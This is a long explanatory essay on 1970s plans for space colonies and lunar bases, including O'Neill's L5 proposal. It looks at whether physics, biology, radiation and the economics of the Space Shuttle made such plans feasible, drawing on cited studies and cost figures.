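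O'Neill's 2,000 builders would each have had to assemble about 42 tonnes a year to finish 500,000 tonnes in six years. He compared this with building large bridges on Earth. The Ames group used a similar figure, 46 tonnes, in *Space Colonization Cost Parametrics*, an appendix on how the total cost varied with the assumptions. Nobody had then built anything large in space. The three Skylab crews had made difficult repairs outside their station, but that was very different from running a smelter and a construction site.

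Slow work would have been expensive because people cost so much to keep in space. At the Ames group's prices, transport and supplies for one worker at L5 would have cost about $2.2 million a year, or about $1.3 million once lunar oxygen was available. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* allows only $100,000 for a year's wages and $122,000 for training. If workers had been half as productive as planned, the project would have needed twice as many of them or twice as long, roughly doubling the cost of keeping them there.

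The colony also had to recycle its air, water and waste and grow its own food. O'Neill based his farms on an experiment in the Philippines, where an agronomist had grown enough on one hectare to feed 72 people by planting several crops together and in quick succession. O'Neill assumed double that yield because the colony would have a perfect climate all year. By 1976 he thought 111 acres, or about 45 hectares, could feed all 10,000 colonists.

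Biologists were more doubtful. John Todd, replying to O'Neill in a collection with Steindl-Rast and other colleagues, drew on ten years of building small enclosed ecosystems for fish. Two of his fish farms had worked well until he and his colleagues added water plants to clean them. The plants apparently released a substance that stopped the algae from growing, and the fish began to run short of oxygen. Todd could open a door or bring in fresh pond water, which colonists in orbit could not do.

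Todd cited an estimate by the ecologist Howard Odum that a stable closed ecosystem needs about 2.5 acres for each person. He guessed that Island One had room for 100 acres, which would support 40 people by Odum's estimate. But Odum's figure was for a self-regulating ecosystem, while O'Neill planned to grow food on intensive farms and clean the air and water with machinery, so it does not show that O'Neill's farms would have failed. Todd's experience with the fish does show that nobody in 1976 could promise the farms would keep working for years, and the Ames group agreed that closed ecosystems needed extensive research.

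O'Neill's customers would also have had to buy many satellites. The Ames group assumed that demand for electricity would grow by 5 per cent a year, and that satellites would take the whole market for new power stations within ten years of the first sales. They admitted that ten years might be optimistic, given the slow progress of nuclear power. They also treated nuclear plants as the cheapest competitor, so a fall in the cost of any other source on the ground would have reduced the colony's income.

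### Supporters and critics

O'Neill's plan attracted many people who had never cared about NASA. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book based on computer models at MIT, had warned that the Earth could not support continued population and industrial growth much beyond 2100. O'Neill offered a way to keep growing, and a place in space for construction workers and farmers as well as astronauts. In 1975 enthusiasts in Tucson, Arizona, founded the L-5 Society to spread the idea and raise money for research. Its first president, Keith Henson, told Michaud that he had made at least 500 photocopies of the Physics Today article himself.

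O'Neill reported that his mail ran 100 to 1 in favour. He also cited a telephone survey in Tucson, in which 45 per cent of people knew about the project and two-thirds of those approved. But the volunteers who ran the survey had just spent a week publicising the idea in the city, so it is weak evidence of opinion in the rest of the country.

Politicians and scientists also took O'Neill seriously. In July 1975 he testified to a House subcommittee, which called orbital colonies "potentially feasible" and recommended raising the space budget by at least a quarter. The astronomer Carl Sagan told the subcommittee that the engineering seemed perfectly well worked out, but that the project would be extremely expensive. NASA gave O'Neill a first six-month grant of $25,000.

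The fiercest argument took place in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, a magazine edited by Stewart Brand, creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Brand published O'Neill's proposal enthusiastically in the autumn of 1975 and then invited well-known people to respond. *Comments on O'Neill's Space Colonies* was almost evenly split, with slightly more responses against the proposal than for it. Brand collected the debate in a book, *Space Colonies*, in 1977.

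Rusty Schweickart, who had flown on Apollo 9, called O'Neill his hero. The microbiologist Lynn Margulis thought the colonies worth studying and saw them as a continuation of life's spread into new environments. But she thought supplying every organism with the right things at the right time might be incredibly complex, and she wanted biologists such as Todd to work with O'Neill. The historian of technology Lewis Mumford dismissed the idea as "infantile fantasies" in technological disguise. E. F. Schumacher, the economist who wrote *Small Is Beautiful*, offered to nominate 500 people for immediate emigration and to donate $1,000 for each one who left, to pay for technology that would help ordinary people on Earth.

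Wilson Clark, who advised California's governor on energy, made the most damaging practical objection. He wrote that enough sunlight reached the ground in most places where people lived, and that collecting it there would cost far less. O'Neill's answer was that a square metre in space receives about ten times as much solar energy in a year as one in Arizona. But the sale of power from space would also have to cover the cost of a mine, a mass driver and a colony.

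Wendell Berry, a Kentucky poet and farmer, objected on moral grounds. He thought that people who believed their resources were unlimited would become limitlessly destructive, and that O'Neill was repeating the mistakes of the American frontier. Berry (1976), in *The Debate Sharpens*, attacked Brand's claim that the experiment would endanger only those who took part. He wrote that taxpayers would have to fund it whether they agreed or not, and that the money would give more power to government and big companies. Brand replied that his job was to raise questions. He doubted that anyone could stop space exploration, but thought it might be made wiser.

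Of the 170 readers who wrote in, 122 were enthusiastic, and nearly all of those were college students. People who write to a magazine are not a representative sample of its readers, and Brand told Berry that the published debate had raised far more misgivings than faith among his readers.

The Space Review's *The god that failed* argues that ordinary Americans never wanted the colonies very much. It cites a 1976 National Geographic article in which Isaac Asimov described a visit to a colony in 2026. Asimov offered readers a job, a bed and a rabbit-meat hot dog, and the reviewer wonders why anyone would have left Earth for that. The letters to O'Neill show that some people badly wanted to go, but they never formed a mass movement.

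### Congress and the official reviews

In 1977 the television programme *60 Minutes* ran a report on O'Neill and his followers. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, responded: "Not one cent for this nutty fantasy." According to Thomas Heppenheimer, who had taken part in the Ames study, this hurt O'Neill's chances of getting more NASA money. A House resolution that looked forward to "self-sustaining communities in space" never left committee. In September 1979 NASA stopped funding research on manufacturing in space by outside groups such as O'Neill's.

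By then his supporters had put most of their hopes in the power satellites. NASA and the Department of Energy studied them together from 1977 to 1980. In 1978 the House passed a bill for another $25 million of research, but the Senate did not pass it. Supporters of small-scale solar power opposed the satellites as another giant centralised project, and other critics feared that the microwave beams would harm wildlife and the upper atmosphere. Hazelrigg, who had analysed the satellites in detail, also blamed lobbying by energy companies and supporters of nuclear fusion.

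Michaud summarises the three official reviews that followed:

- **Department of Energy, 1980:** the satellites could become an option after 2000, but the country's other sources of electricity appeared adequate.
- **National Academy of Sciences, 1981:** the difficulties were serious enough that the government should spend nothing on developing them for the next ten years.
- **Office of Technology Assessment, 1981:** Congress's technical advisers thought that too little was known about the technology, the economics and the environmental effects to decide either way.

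The joint study had found no major scientific or technological barrier to building the satellites, so the reviewers' doubts do not prove the idea impossible, but they left O'Neill without the customer his colonies needed. President Carter's administration had already cut the satellites from its budget in January 1980, and an attempt in Congress to restore $5.5 million failed.

### What engineers have built since

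In the first half of 1977, O'Neill, the MIT engineer Henry Kolm and a group of volunteers built the first working model of a mass driver. That year O'Neill also founded the Space Studies Institute, which used private donations to continue work on the mass driver and on processing lunar soil.

Nobody has yet put a mass driver on the Moon. Existing ones can launch only small payloads, according to cislunarspace.cn's *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (2026). In a report cited there, the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank, says a commercially viable lunar system could be ready by the mid-2030s with enough funding.

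SpaceX now wants to build a mass driver on the Moon. Fortune's *Pure insanity* (2026) describes the company's plan for a lunar factory that would make satellites mostly from local materials, with chips shipped from Earth, and launch them with the mass driver. David reports in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon* that Musk, SpaceX's founder, wants the satellites for AI computing. O'Neill planned to launch raw soil, which would withstand an acceleration of 29 times Earth's gravity. Satellites full of electronics would need either tougher parts or a longer track with gentler acceleration.

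Engineers have made more progress with sending power by microwave. Tests on the ground had already reached an overall efficiency of 54 per cent when O'Neill wrote his 1976 article. In 2023 a California Institute of Technology experiment sent enough power across a short gap aboard an orbiting spacecraft to light small lamps. It also aimed a beam at the Earth, and a receiver on the university's roof detected it. The experiment was a test of the transmitter, and the beam was far too weak to supply anyone with electricity.

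## Did physics rule it out?

Every plan of the period, from Horizon's buried tanks to O'Neill's cylinders, began with chemical rockets lifting people and cargo off the Earth. Physics would have ruled these plans out if no rocket could lift enough, or if people could not stay alive and healthy where the rockets took them.

### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward. Engineers measure the difficulty of a trip by its delta-v, the total change of speed a spacecraft must produce to make it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation that links delta-v to propellant:

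Δv = c × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the delta-v, c is the speed at which the exhaust leaves the rocket, m₀ is the rocket's mass before firing, m₁ is its mass afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm. The difference between the two masses is the propellant burned. The FAA's *Rockets and Launch Vehicles*, a textbook chapter from the American aviation regulator, calls it one of the most useful relationships in rocket propulsion. Turned round, it gives the mass ratio, which is how many times heavier the rocket must be at the start than at the end:

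m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / c)

Because delta-v is in the exponent of the rocket equation, each additional amount of delta-v equal to the exhaust speed multiplies the starting mass by about 2.7.

Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second. Nearly eight of that is orbital speed, and the rest is lost to gravity and air resistance on the way up. A good engine burning hydrogen with oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket's mass at liftoff must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times its mass once the propellant is burned. That makes propellant 88 per cent of the liftoff mass. Kerosene and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3.3 kilometres a second, which raises the ratio to about 17 and the propellant to 94 per cent.

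Whatever remains has to include the tanks, engines and electronics as well as the payload. If this hardware made up 10 per cent of the rocket's loaded weight, not counting payload, a single-stage hydrogen rocket could deliver 2 per cent of its liftoff weight to orbit. At 12 per cent, it could deliver nothing. A kerosene rocket with the same proportion of hardware would not reach orbit even without a payload, although kerosene is dense and so needs lighter tanks.

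Engineers get round this by staging, or dropping empty tanks and engines on the way up. With the same assumptions and two equal stages, the hydrogen rocket delivers about 7 per cent and the kerosene rocket 2.4 per cent. Real rockets are in this range. The Saturn V that launched Skylab weighed about 2,860 tonnes, 83 per cent of it propellant and 3 per cent payload, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Ad Astra per Aspera*. The same article lists the Shuttle's payload as 5.5 per cent, which must include the winged orbiter, since the cargo alone was little more than 1 per cent.

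*Cold Equations of Spaceflight* (2005), a polemic against NASA's cancelled attempts at a one-piece reusable spaceplane, claims that such vehicles "violated basic laws of physics and engineering". Its own figures don't support so strong a claim. It puts propellant at 92 per cent of launch mass, which leaves 8 per cent for everything else, including wings, landing gear and a heat shield. With so small a margin, an airliner to orbit was unlikely to succeed, but the rocket equation did not rule it out.

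Earth's gravity could easily have made orbit harder to reach. If the planet had the same density but a radius 50 per cent larger, reaching orbit would take about 50 per cent more delta-v, and a hydrogen rocket would need a mass ratio of nearly 25. *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here* reports NASA astronaut Don Pettit's view that the giant leap was reaching Earth orbit, not stepping onto the Moon.

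### From low orbit to the Moon

A ship in low Earth orbit still needs about 4.1 kilometres a second to reach an orbit around the Moon, and another 2.2 to land. These figures come from the National Space Society's *Earth Surface to Low Orbit*, an appendix to the 1975 Ames study of a space colony. With the best hydrogen engines, the mass ratio for the two steps together is about 4. The vehicle in the appendix had a mass of roughly 4,180 tonnes in low orbit and landed 821 tonnes of payload, so each kilogram on the Moon required about five in low orbit. (The group's cost estimate allowed a more cautious eight.)

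The weight ratios for the two journeys multiply, so if a rocket like Skylab's Saturn V puts 3 per cent of its weight into low orbit, delivering a kilogram of food to the lunar surface requires about 160 kilograms on the launch pad. Anything that has to come home requires more, because lifting a kilogram from the surface to lunar orbit takes half a kilogram of propellant, which the ship must first land.

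Pettit concludes in *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* that humanity will never have thriving outposts if it brings everything from Earth, and he suggests making fuel, air and building materials on site. He may be right about thriving, but scientists have kept a station at the South Pole since 1957 with most of their supplies flown in. The rocket equation determines how large a supply fleet a base needs, and a government that wants the base badly enough can provide that fleet.

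### Thirty-three megajoules

Reaching orbit takes little energy. A kilogram in low Earth orbit has about 33 megajoules more energy than a kilogram on the ground, roughly 29 from its speed and 4 from its height. That is about 9 kilowatt-hours, or around a dollar of electricity, while launch prices per kilogram have stayed more than a thousand times higher.

This gap shows that no law about energy keeps the price in the thousands of dollars. It does not show that a rocket could get anywhere near a dollar, though enthusiasts have sometimes taken it as a promise that spaceflight will one day cost little more than its energy. A rocket has to lift its own energy supply and the material it pushes against, while an electric train draws its power from a wire and pushes against the rails. Even an airliner takes its oxygen from the air, whereas about five-sixths of the propellant in a hydrogen rocket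 is oxygen carried from the ground.

The Saturn V burned about 26 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram of Skylab. Propellant releases very roughly 10 megajoules a kilogram, so this was about eight times the energy the payload had in orbit. But 26 kilograms of kerosene and liquid oxygen would cost only tens of dollars. Most of the price of a launch is for the vehicle and the people who build and fly it. Physics affects that price indirectly, because engineers have to make a huge vehicle extremely light and run its engines close to their limits.

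O'Neill's mass driver was meant to avoid the limits of the rocket equation, because the track stays on the ground and the load carries no propellant. It suits the Moon, which has no air. On Earth, a load leaving such a track at orbital speed would hit the thickest part of the atmosphere.

### Engines near their limit

Rocket speeds rose quickly in the 1950s and 1960s because engineers built bigger rockets, added stages and learned to handle liquid hydrogen. After that, better chemical propellants could add little more speed.

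In a chemical engine, burning heats the exhaust gas and a nozzle turns the heat into motion. The exhaust speed rises with the square root of the gas temperature and falls with the square root of the mass of its molecules. Hydrogen is the lightest fuel and burns very hot, which is why Tsiolkovsky suggested it in 1903. Burning it with oxygen releases about 13.4 megajoules per kilogram of propellant. If all this energy became motion, the exhaust would leave at 5.2 kilometres a second, a limit for these propellants that better pumps or nozzles could not raise.

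| Engine | Exhaust speed in a vacuum | Mass ratio to low orbit | Propellant at liftoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-2, on the upper stages of the Saturn V | 4.1 km/s | 9.7 | 90% |
| Space Shuttle main engine | 4.5 km/s | 8.2 | 88% |
| A perfect hydrogen engine | 5.2 km/s | 6.1 | 84% |

The J-2 first flew in 1966 and was already at 80 per cent of the limit for hydrogen and oxygen. The Shuttle's engine reached 86 per cent fifteen years later. Even with an engine at the limit, a rocket would still be more than four-fifths propellant. In the late 1960s the American company Rocketdyne tested a mixture of hydrogen, lithium and fluorine that slightly exceeded that limit. But molten lithium and fluorine are dangerous to store in a rocket, and nobody has flown an engine that burns this mixture.

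Anyone who knew the chemistry could therefore have seen in 1961 that spacecraft could not follow Stine's speed curve without an entirely different engine. Forecasters who expected faster spacecraft were relying on exhaust speed, which had almost stopped increasing. This limit did not apply to cost. Engineers could still make rockets cheaper to build or reusable without improving the exhaust, so forecasts of cheaper spacecraft needed a different argument.

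### The nuclear rocket

The most promising replacement, a nuclear engine called NERVA, was already being tested in Nevada. The Space Task Group planned to use it in its nuclear stage. NERVA had grown out of Project Rover, a reactor programme begun in 1955 at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Because a reactor supplied the heat without burning anything, the exhaust could be pure hydrogen, whose molecules are a ninth as heavy as those of steam. At the same temperature, this makes the exhaust nearly three times as fast, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Reactors have to run cooler than a flame, so in practice the exhaust was about twice as fast.

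Koenig (1986), in *Experience Gained from the Space Nuclear Rocket Program (Rover)*, gives a history of the tests. The first reactor, Kiwi-A, ran for five minutes in 1959 at 70 megawatts, and vibration damaged its graphite core. Other early reactors cracked or leaked. By the end of the 1960s the engineers had solved most of these problems:

- NRX-6 ran for 62 minutes at 1,100 megawatts, longer than its designers had set out to show.
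- Phoebus-2A reached 4,080 megawatts, about the heat output of a large nuclear power station, and ran for 12 minutes near that level.
- XE, a prototype of the complete flight engine, started 28 times in a chamber that imitated the conditions of space.

A smaller reactor, Pewee, achieved the highest exhaust speed. The University of Wisconsin gives a figure equivalent to 8.2 kilometres a second, twice that of the J-2.

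For the trip from low Earth orbit to lunar orbit, NERVA would have cut the mass ratio from about 2.5 to 1.7, so a ship would have needed less than half as much propellant. The advantage grows with the length of the journey. For a Mars expedition with a delta-v of 8 kilometres a second, the ratio falls from 5.9 to 2.8. But NASA planned to start the engine only in orbit, so chemical rockets would still have had to launch the ship, its reactor and its hydrogen from Earth. The Ames group considered NERVA in 1975 and chose the Shuttle's chemical engine instead. Ships that could refill with lunar oxygen at L5 would need so little propellant from Earth that NERVA would lose most of its advantage.

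The United States ended the programme in January 1973, before any flight. Koenig puts the total cost at about $1.5 billion, while the University of Wisconsin estimates about $1 billion for the years from 1959. Koenig judges that the tests had revealed no technological barrier to a working engine. This is a little stronger than the evidence, because the tests had not shown that an engine could meet the design goal of running for ten hours with up to 60 starts.

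NERVA had no mission after the government gave up on sending people to Mars. Its supporters proposed using it to move cargo between orbits, but analysts found that chemical rockets would do this more cheaply. *Atomic energy*, a history of nuclear propulsion, reports that many in Congress had also turned against a larger version of the engine because they saw it as a first step towards a $200 billion Mars expedition. By 1971, the Saturn V was out of production and NERVA depended on the Shuttle, which had no need for a nuclear engine, to reach orbit.

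Something similar happened half a century later to DRACO, a nuclear rocket project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2020. Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025) reports that the agency gave up in 2025 because the benefits no longer justified the costs. Lower launch prices make an engine that saves propellant less valuable, and The Space Review reports that the agency's deputy director blamed them for the decision, along with doubts about whether this was the best kind of nuclear engine.

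Nobody has yet flown a rocket of NERVA's type. NASA is now trying another kind of nuclear rocket, in which a reactor generates electricity to drive a weak but very efficient thruster. In October it was aiming to launch the spacecraft, SR-1 Freedom, in 2028 (NASA, 2026), and in November it completed a major design review (NASA, 2026).

### Radiation, gravity, night and dust

Earth and its magnetic field shield astronauts in low orbit from much of the radiation in space, but astronauts on the Moon lose most of that protection. In 2019, a detector on China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 1.4 millisieverts a day on the lunar surface, more than twice the dose aboard the International Space Station. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for harm to the body. At that rate, a year on the surface without shielding would expose an astronaut to about 500 millisieverts. The US limit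 for nuclear workers is 50 a year, and NASA's limit for an astronaut's entire career is 600.

Solar storms are a more sudden danger. A very large one struck in August 1972, between the last two Apollo flights, and could have made astronauts on the Moon seriously ill.

Builders can deal with both by burying the base, as the Army's engineers proposed in 1959. About three metres of lunar soil would give as much shielding as the Ames group wanted for its torus. A bulldozer could pile up the soil on the Moon, but the builders of an orbital colony would have to ship it in.

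A ship on its way to Mars has no soil to shield it from radiation. NASA's Curiosity probe measured about 1.8 millisieverts of radiation a day during its flight there in 2011 and 2012. At that rate, von Braun's 21-month expedition would have given each astronaut about 1,100 millisieverts, well over the present limit. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer. Many people would have volunteered despite that risk. The rule is uncertain because it comes mostly from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received a different kind of radiation all at once. Even after the ten-day flight of Artemis II in April 2026, only 28 people have left low Earth orbit, none for as long as two weeks.

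Weightlessness was a better-known problem by 2000. Without enough exercise, astronauts lose 1 to 1.5 per cent of the bone in their hips every month, and their muscles shrink. Crews now exercise for about two hours a day, which greatly reduces the damage, though some astronauts have not regained all their bone a year after landing. In 1994 and 1995 the Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov spent 437 days on Mir and was able to walk soon after his return. His flight suggested that at least some people's bones could withstand a voyage to Mars.

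Nobody knows whether lunar gravity, a sixth of the Earth's, is enough to keep people healthy. The longest stay on the Moon lasted three days. Japanese researchers kept mice at lunar gravity in a centrifuge on the International Space Station and reported in 2023 that the mice kept their muscle mass, but some of their muscle fibres still changed type. An experiment on mice lasting a few weeks is poor evidence of how a child would develop on the Moon. O'Neill's cylinders were meant to avoid the question by rotating to simulate the Earth's gravity, but nobody has lived in one.

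During the two-week lunar night the temperature falls below −170 °C. A base using 10 kilowatts would need about 3,500 kilowatt-hours for the night. Storing that much energy would have taken more than 100 tonnes of the nickel-cadmium batteries of the 1970s, and would still take nearly 20 tonnes of modern lithium ones. This is why the Army's planners chose nuclear reactors. Small plutonium generators kept Apollo's scientific instruments working through the nights until NASA switched the instruments off in 1977, but a base needs far more power. In 2025 NASA set a goal of landing a 100-kilowatt reactor by 2030. Even a robot has trouble surviving the night without nuclear heat or power. Blue Ghost, an American commercial lander, worked through two weeks of daylight in March 2025 but only a few hours after sunset.

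Lunar dust is sharp, because no wind or water has worn it smooth, and it clings to surfaces. After three days it had scratched the Apollo astronauts' visors, stiffened the joints of their suits and leaked past the seals on boxes of rock samples. It also gave Harrison Schmitt, the geologist on Apollo 17, what he called lunar hay fever. A NASA device on the Blue Ghost lander used electric fields to clear dust from test panels. At a base that ran for years, airlocks, bearings and people's lungs would also have to withstand the dust, and three-day visits could not test whether they would.

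### Air, water and food

A person needs about five kilograms of food, oxygen and drinking water a day, so a base of twelve people that recycled nothing would use about 22 tonnes a year. Supplying it would require launching 110 tonnes into low orbit each year, a little more than Skylab's Saturn V carried in one launch. Crew changes, washing water and spare parts would add to this, but a small base could still manage without a closed ecosystem.

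Recycling reduces the supplies that must come from Earth. The International Space Station recovers 98 per cent of its water, including from sweat and urine, a level NASA first reached in 2023. Oxygen is harder to recover. Machines on the station split water into oxygen, which the crew breathe, and hydrogen, which a reactor can combine with the carbon dioxide they breathe out to make water again. But the reaction also turns half of the hydrogen into methane, which the station vents into space. That leaves only enough hydrogen to treat about half of the carbon dioxide, so the system can recover only about half of the oxygen. Almost all the food still comes from Earth.

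A colony that could survive without supply ships would have to close all these loops and grow its own food. The most famous attempt was Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse of 1.3 hectares in Arizona, where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the concrete walls absorbed carbon dioxide that the plants could have turned back into oxygen. After sixteen months the oxygen had fallen from 21 per cent of the air to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in. Most of the pollinating insects died out. Todd had described much the same trouble on a smaller scale in his fish ponds.

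The farm did better than its reputation, supplying more than 80 per cent of the food, though the crew were often hungry. But it took up about 250 square metres per person, and O'Neill had allowed 45. His farms should have yielded more per square metre because they would have had constant sunshine, while Arizona's winter clouds and the greenhouse frame cut the light. However, they would have needed to yield more than five times as much.

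Smaller and simpler systems have worked better. Soviet researchers in Siberia kept three people in a sealed chamber for six months in 1972 and 1973, recycling nearly all the air and most of the water. In 2017 and 2018 Chinese volunteers took turns, four at a time, living in a Beijing laboratory called Lunar Palace 1, which ran for 370 days and recycled about 98 per cent of its materials. Both had technicians and spare parts nearby. The experiments are good evidence that a few people can live this way for a year, but they don't show whether 10,000 could do so for decades.

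The Moon makes the last step harder because plants and people need carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, and the Moon is short of all three (McKay, McKay and Duke, 1992, in the NASA volume *Space Resources*). Ice near the poles could supply hydrogen, but in 2000 scientists had only indirect evidence that the ice existed.

### What was forbidden, expensive or untested

Very few of the forecasts broke a physical law. Stine's near-infinite speed did, since nothing with mass can reach the speed of light.

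A small lunar base needed no new discovery. By 2000 engineers had flown rockets big enough to supply one, joined ships in orbit, kept crews in space for six months at a time and run equipment through the lunar night. They had not combined these abilities on the Moon, and the first crew would surely have had trouble with dust and power. But residents could have returned to Earth if their bones weakened or the air system failed. The rocket equation, the shielding and the long lunar night made such a base expensive.

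The Mars landing is a harder case. Rockets could have launched the ship in pieces, and Polyakov's flight later showed that a man could endure 14 months of weightlessness. But the crew would have needed life support that worked for 21 months without spare parts from Earth, which nobody had built in 1969. Engineers might well have built it by 2000 if they had started early.

The orbital colony depended on biology that no one had shown to be either workable or impossible. O'Neill could reasonably argue that tests on Earth would settle the question, but those tests would be slow, because problems in a sealed farm take years to appear and children take decades to grow up. A self-sufficient colony by 2000 therefore required the tests to start almost at once and succeed the first time.

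## Did economics stop it?

Forecasters could use the rocket equation to calculate how much mass a base or a colony would require them to launch, but not what each launch would cost. For launch costs, most American forecasters of the 1970s relied on NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle. O'Neill, for example, planned to build his cargo rocket from Shuttle parts.

### The case for the Shuttle

In 1969 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, hoped for a shuttle that would carry 50,000 pounds to orbit for $1 million to $2.5 million a flight, according to Heppenheimer. Budget officials wanted evidence that the shuttle would save money. NASA hired Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm chaired by Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory.

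*Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972) compared several ways of running the American space programme from 1979 to 1990. The country could keep its existing expendable rockets, develop better ones, or build a shuttle and a tug for moving satellites to and from higher orbits. NASA and the Department of Defense supplied the list of missions. The full list needed 624 shuttle flights in twelve years, or 52 a year. A shorter list, without some of the military missions, needed 514, or about 43 a year.

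Heiss and Morgenstern concluded that the Shuttle would pay for itself at 25 to 30 flights a year, even if the government required a return of 10 per cent after inflation. That seemed to leave a safe margin, because they estimated that American space activity in the late 1960s had been equivalent to 61 Shuttle flights a year. The table gives their totals for the shorter list, in billions of 1970 dollars.

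| | New expendable rockets | Shuttle and tug |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and building the launch system | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Launches | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Satellites and other payloads | 29.0 | 22.5 |
| Total | 39.7 | 34.7 |

Launch costs of $4.8 billion for 514 flights come to about $9.3 million a flight, below the limit of about $10 million that Heiss and Morgenstern thought acceptable. But with development included, the Shuttle was the more expensive way to launch things, by about $1.5 billion. All of the net saving came from the satellites, which astronauts would bring back for repair. Refurbishing a satellite was expected to cost 39 per cent of the price of a new one.

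That saving never materialized. NASA did not build the tug, so the Shuttle could not reach most of the satellites worth repairing. Rescues were rare, though in 1984 a Shuttle crew brought home two communications satellites that had failed to reach their proper orbits, and both later flew again.

Heiss and Morgenstern based their calculation on satellites, so it had little to do with people living in space. They left lunar expeditions out of their main conclusions because nobody knew whether the country would pay for them. They warned that "any investment can only be justified by its goals", and that the Shuttle's supporters had to show what it was for.

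NASA kept counting on a high flight rate. The agency listed 581 flights when the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed its estimates in 1973. *More, Better, Cheaper*, a chapter in a later NASA book, still projected more than fifty flights a year.

### What the flights cost

The Shuttle flew 135 times between April 1981 and July 2011, averaging about four and a half flights a year. It flew nine times in 1985, its busiest year. NASA lost two of its orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and the fourteen people aboard them.

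Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated that the Space Shuttle programme had cost more than $192 billion in 2010 dollars by the end of 2010 (Pielke 2011, *Space Shuttle Costs*). That is about $1.5 billion a flight over the life of the programme, or $1.2 billion counting only the Shuttle's operating years.

One dollar of 1970 equals roughly $4.65 of 2010, so the comparison with Mathematica's estimates looks like this:

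| | Estimate in 1972 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average flights a year | 43 | 4.5 |
| Cost per flight in operation, 2010 dollars | $43 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost per flight including development, 2010 dollars | $111 million | $1.5 billion |

The operating figures are not exactly comparable, because Pielke's includes Shuttle improvements and a replacement for Challenger. The figures that include development are easier to compare and differ by a factor of about fourteen.

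NASA's yearly spending was not the main reason the forecasts failed. Heiss and Morgenstern expected launches to cost $495 million a year in the late 1980s, or about $2.3 billion in 2010 dollars. From 1991 to 2010, NASA spent an average of $4.7 billion a year, about twice their estimate, but flew only about a ninth as often as they had expected.

Pielke and Byerly had anticipated much of this. In 1992 they used eight years of the Shuttle's record to forecast the next two decades, predicting eight flights a year at about $800 million each. The Shuttle averaged 4.7 flights a year at about $1 billion each. Their forecast of the flight rate was still too optimistic, but the Shuttle's operating record was a far better guide than the engineers' estimates.

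### High fixed costs and few flights

Many of the costs of a launch programme stay much the same however often it flies. Engineers and flight controllers draw salaries all year, and launch pads need maintenance between launches. This gives a simple formula:

cost per flight = fixed cost per year ÷ flights per year + extra cost of one more flight

Pielke's yearly figures show the effect clearly. The last column is approximate because he lists spending by fiscal year and flights by calendar year.

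| Year | Spending in 2010 dollars | Flights | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $5.6 billion | 9 | $0.6 billion |
| 1997 | $4.1 billion | 8 | $0.5 billion |
| 1999 | $3.9 billion | 3 | $1.3 billion |
| 2004 | $5.0 billion | 0 | |
| 2009 | $3.8 billion | 5 | $0.8 billion |

NASA spent nearly as much on the Shuttle in 1999 as in 1997, but flew it three times instead of eight. In 2004, while engineers worked on making it safer after the Columbia accident, NASA spent $5 billion on the Shuttle without flying it at all.

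If the fixed cost is $3.5 billion a year and each flight adds $100 million, a flight costs $800 million at five flights a year, $450 million at ten, and $240 million at 25. Even at 50 flights a year, it would cost $170 million, four times Mathematica's estimate.

High costs can also drive customers away. If NASA charged the full $240 million for each of 25 flights, some satellite owners would find an expendable rocket cheaper. If their leaving cut the number of flights by ten, the remaining 15 would cost about $333 million each, and more customers would leave. Eventually only a customer with no alternative would remain. With a budget of $4 billion a year, that customer would pay $3.5 billion in fixed costs and have enough left for five flights.

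This is close to NASA's position in the 1990s and 2000s, but high Shuttle prices were not the only cause. At first, NASA charged too little. According to *More, Better, Cheaper*, its planned prices were one-third to two-thirds of those for expendable rockets and did not include the original development cost. Satellite owners were willing to pay these prices, but NASA could not prepare the orbiters fast enough.

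After the Challenger accident, the Reagan administration reserved the Shuttle mainly for military payloads, research missions and building a space station. Resources' *Space transportation policy* explains that NASA expected a backlog, so most commercial satellites had to go back to conventional rockets. The shortage of flights had cost the Shuttle its paying customers, and losing them gave NASA less reason to fly more often.

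There may never have been enough work for fifty flights a year. In 1980 the United States launched fewer than twenty rockets into orbit. Satellites were lasting longer, so their owners needed fewer replacements, and the Shuttle could carry several at once. Heiss and Morgenstern had tested their conclusion against nearly 200 lists of missions, but with so few flights the Shuttle would not have paid for itself.

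### How the budget cap shaped the design

In May 1971 the White House budget office proposed capping NASA's annual spending at $3.2 billion for the next five years. According to Heppenheimer, NASA's George Low responded with a plan that limited the Shuttle to about $1 billion a year. NASA had wanted a winged orbiter and a winged booster that would both fly back to a runway. Grumman, one of the companies studying the Shuttle, estimated that spending on such a system would peak at $2.2 billion a year.

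NASA replaced the winged booster with two solid-fuel rockets, which parachuted into the sea for reuse. It also moved the orbiter's propellant into a large external tank, which was lost on every flight. Mathematica estimated that the fully reusable system would cost $12.8 billion to set up and $4.6 million a flight, while the kind NASA chose would cost about $7.5 billion to set up and $9.3 million a flight.

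On paper, NASA made a sensible trade. It saved more than $5 billion at the start and added about $2.4 billion to the cost of 514 flights. Interest made the trade look even better, because the extra costs came years later.

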